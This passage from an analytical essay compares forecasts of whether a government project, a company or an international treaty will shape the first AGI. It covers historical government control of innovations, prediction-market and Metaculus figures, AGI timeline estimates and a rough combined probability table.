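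A separate count of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 gives lower figures. The total is fractional because the count splits credit for innovations with several developers. It treats the US government as in control if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. By that measure, the government controlled 28% of cases overall, 35% of those from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those from other years. The share was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars today and 24% for cheaper ones. Giving the expensive projects three times as much weight raises the overall figure to 31%, close to the workshop's 34%.

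The samples are very small. Only eight of the innovations were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. If it had controlled one more, the share would have risen from 38% to 50%.

The coding is also open to dispute. The count records no government control over the airplane, because the Wright brothers worked privately, yet American aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War. It also records none over the decoding of the human genome, although the government largely funded that work. The defence is that these choices are approximations, and that nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough or an expensive effort to scale up existing methods. But if the coding depends on the original inventors, AI is already a private technology, since researchers invented neural networks decades ago with little government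 involvement. A count based on who first built each technology on a large scale would probably show more government control.

### Why Metaculus gives a lower figure

Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's forecasts, has asked since November 2021 whether the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The estimate has barely changed since an early version of the question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), showed 10% with 90 forecasters. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives 12% for October 2025, and Metaculus showed 11% with 97 forecasters between July and October 2026. IAPS cites 13% from early 2025 for a similar question about "transformative AI".

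These estimates are about a third of the workshop's 34%, even though the Metaculus probability should be higher, all else being equal. The workshop considered only AI that an American developer builds by 2035, while the Metaculus question covers every government, including China's, and does not have to be settled until 2099.

Definitions probably explain much of the gap. A company under government contract can pass the IAPS test, but someone answering the Metaculus question might well call its work a private project. In the workshop's forecast, the two forms in which a government laboratory finishes the work alone (from the start or after nationalisation midway) have a combined chance of only 8%, which is close to the Metaculus figure.

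A related Metaculus estimate supports this reading. Forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first group to develop AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation. Adding the 11% for a government project gives 98%, which suggests that most forecasters treated the two as alternatives, although a project can easily be both under the IAPS definition.

The choice of forecasters may matter too. Policy experts know how governments work but may overestimate what governments will do. IAPS notes that skilled forecasters beat subject experts over periods of about a year, though there is much less evidence about longer periods. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on government AI projects may also take the idea more seriously than most. But the workshop's professional forecasters still gave an average of 28%, so expertise cannot explain the whole difference.

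Forecasts are higher when the question is whether a government will take over any AI company, even one that is not in the lead. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of this before 2029 at 20% in October 2025. By June 2026 the Metaculus figure was 23%, with 111 forecasters. Bettors on Kalshi, a real-money market, put the chance of a takeover before 2030 at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). In October 2025, traders on Manifold, which mostly uses play money, gave a 43% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise a frontier laboratory by 2035.

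Small differences between such figures mean little. Octagon AI (2026) reports that the Kalshi price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later. It found nothing to explain the rise.

Forecasters also expect a large project to start fairly soon. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus' median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Both dates fit with an 11% chance of success, because a project could start late and lose to a company, or consist mainly of subsidies that leave companies in charge.

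### How likely is a treaty?

Forecasts of an agreement cover events ranging from a new organisation to an enforced halt. The moratorium figure below comes from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. The others come from Metaculus, where the question on a new organisation is *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be...*.

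| Event | Chance | When forecast | People forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members, before 2029 | 35% | July 2026 | 86 |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | October 2025 | 22 |
| The US and China sign such a treaty | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035 | October 2025 | 26 |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | 144 |
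| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI, by the end of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | 9 |

A treaty that "controls or monitors" development might only let each country see what the other was training, without slowing either down. The 9% estimate is more relevant to treaty-bound development because it is the probability of an actual limit, and far more people contributed to it.

The figures for signing a treaty are higher than those for being party to one, which makes sense because governments sometimes sign treaties they never ratify. The United States signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. Still, a gap of 10 to 15 points seems large, and the small groups of forecasters may explain part of it.

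Manifold's question about a moratorium has stricter terms. To count, a moratorium must restrict the training or deployment of frontier systems and be seriously enforced. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against everyone else. An American-led halt that China opposed could count under the second option.

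Manifold puts the chance of a strict moratorium at 23%, close to the 25% that Metaculus gives for a treaty by 2035 that might only monitor development. The moratorium should be much less likely than the treaty. Both figures could be right if a moratorium would usually come from a coalition without China, but more likely, Manifold's nine traders are too few to produce a reliable estimate.

In May 2026, Manifold showed an 8% chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027. Metaculus showed 9% for an agreement before 2029, so if both were right, the two extra years would add only one percentage point. Manifold's price may be too high, since low prices on thin markets often overstate the chance of unusual events. Traders have little reason to correct a price that is a few points too high when the gain is small and slow to arrive.

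Forecasters had become more pessimistic about a treaty by late 2025. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be...* gave a 35% chance that the US and China would sign one by 2030 and a 58% chance by 2035. Both figures had fallen sharply by October 2025. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a smaller fall for 2030, from 19% to 16% over three months.

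All these forecasts came before Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026. The dialogue should make a monitoring agreement somewhat more likely, but it is a weaker reason to expect limits on training, because neither government has proposed any.

### Restrictions on a single release

A government might more easily stop one product from reaching the public. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was also 50% by 2030.

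The export-control order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. The institute ruled that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The panel's 50% forecast therefore covers only interventions before a model's release.

Panellists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI was already dangerous enough to justify one. They also pointed to the enforcement powers the European Union gained in August 2026. Others thought companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, or that governments would keep regulating how people use AI rather than what companies release. If the institute repeated the survey now, the estimates would probably be higher. But a company would still control training if its release were blocked, so we can infer little about the chance of state control, even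 from a 50% chance of a blocked release.

### A workshop from 2023

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. They compared four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI took off and how well companies and countries cooperated. On average only five or six people answered each question.

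One estimate was that controls on AI hardware would reduce the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 from 68% to 51%. It is too early to check that, but one group also wrote a detailed story about how governments might agree to a pause:

- **2025.** OpenAI develops GPT-5 in the middle of the year.
- **2026.** Terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries with real and fabricated material. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow.
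- **Afterwards.** The United States leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above roughly 10^28 operations. China complies because the treaty gives it access to AI chips.

The story was an illustration, not a forecast, so its errors do not count against anyone's forecasting record, but they do show which details informed people found plausible. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, close to the date in the story. Neither a comparable blackmail campaign nor a treaty has followed.

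The story was most mistaken about China, which it put at least five years behind and still unable to match GPT-4 at the time of the pause. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be only about two months on each of three measures. The collective forecast on an earlier public question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was more accurate than the story. It was 83%, and the answer turned out to be yes in May 2024.

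The mistake about how far China lags affects the prospects for a treaty as well as the technology. China would have had much to gain from accepting limits in return for chips if it were five years behind, but it is only a few months behind and has less to gain. American companies also have a competitor close enough to make a pause look risky.

### How the answer depends on timing

Forecasts of who will build AGI also depend on when it arrives, and here the disagreement spans more than 20 years.

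| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | November 2030 | July to October 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AGI | 2047 | April to May 2026 |
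| Experts on the institute's panel | AGI | 2050 | April to May 2026 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast rests largely on an estimate by METR. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

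Lifland and colleagues extended several trends, such as the quality of AI systems' research judgement and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Most of these methods give a date between early 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that can replace human researchers. The methods rely on much of the same recent evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it looks. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and either would make their dates wrong.

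The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast several times. In April 2025 it published a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. By the end of that year it had moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The frequent updates suggest that the group pays attention to evidence, but governments should not plan as if the November date were settled.

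Others think the group moved too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. Building AI that outperforms experts in every field may also require data from the outside world, which faster research would not supply. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing top researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but still considers superintelligence that year a realistic possibility.

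*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The panel's median date of 2050 and its 25% chance of AGI by 2039 both assume that this happens. Multiplying the probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel may have underestimated recent progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR estimated this task length at 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The panel also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic.

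Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could use AI to replace its researchers years before a commercial product outperforms skilled people in every non-physical job. But a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

If the AI Futures Project is right, the workshop's 34% is probably too high. AI that could replace a company's researchers would probably pass the AIR-10 test, and several participants thought the government would have too little time if such AI arrived early. IAPS concludes that a project within a few years would have to rely on companies' staff, through a contract or consortium.

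The chance of a treaty depends even more on timing. Metaculus' forecast of 16% by 2030 implies a chance of about 4% a year, and the rise to 25% by 2035 implies about 2% a year after that. If those rates are roughly right, the chance of a treaty during 2027 is about 4%. If the later rate lasted until 2050, the chance of a treaty by then would be a little under one half, but nobody knows whether the yearly chance will stay constant after 2030. Such a treaty might also only monitor development.

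A later AGI would also allow more time for an accident to change minds and make an agreement easier to sign. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The panel gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. However, chips and efficient training methods would also have more time to spread, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

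### A rough combination of the forecasts

These forecasts can be combined only with several assumptions, some of them guesses:

1. Somebody will build AIR-10 by the end of 2035 unless a treaty prevents it.
2. A treaty has a 12% chance of preventing it. This takes Metaculus' 25% for a treaty by 2035 and assumes that about half of such treaties would be strict enough and early enough.
3. If no treaty prevents it, an American developer has a 75% chance of being first and a Chinese one 25%. The source is Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024), which stood at 25% in October 2025 with only 17 forecasters. The largest model need not be the first AIR-10, so this is a poor substitute for a direct forecast.
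4. If an American developer is first, there is a 34% chance that the project is state-led, as the IAPS workshop estimated.
5. If a Chinese developer is first, the chance is 50%. This is a guess, since Chinese companies now appear to make their own training decisions but the state could take over quickly.

The chance that nothing prevents AIR-10 is then 88%. An American developer is first in 66% of all cases, with the state leading in 22% and a company in 44%. A Chinese developer is first in 22%, split equally between the state and companies. The second column below replaces assumptions 3 to 5 with Metaculus' forecast of 11% for a government project in any country.

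| Outcome by the end of 2035 | Using the IAPS estimate | Using the Metaculus estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty prevents AIR-10 | 12% | 12% |
| A state-led project builds it first | 33% | 10% |
| A company builds it first, without state leadership | 55% | 78% |

A company is the most likely builder in both columns, but the chance of state control is more than three times as high in one column as in the other. The guess about China matters less. If every Chinese project were state-led, the chance of state control in the first column would rise from 33% to 44%.

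The table is not a forecast of the three paths, because a treaty can exist alongside either light regulation or state control. A company that trained AIR-10 under international inspection would appear in the bottom row, even though it would be on the treaty path. A company whose model the government seized a week after training ended would also appear in that row.

The probabilities also rest on different assumptions. The IAPS participants assumed that an American developer succeeds by 2035, which rules out worlds where a treaty prevents it. The treaty forecasters made no such assumption, and some of their 25% probably comes from worlds where AI progresses slowly and there is little to prevent. AIR-10 and Metaculus' general AI are also different systems. Metaculus' version needs some physical ability, such as assembling a model car, and could arrive years after AI that speeds up research.

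The outcomes are also not independent. A disaster or a sudden Chinese advance could make governments more willing both to take over AI companies and to negotiate, and each would reduce the company's share. AI that reached AIR-10 in 2027 would raise that share by leaving little time for either. Multiplying average probabilities ignores these links, so the 55% could be much too low if progress is very fast, or much too high if a crisis comes first.
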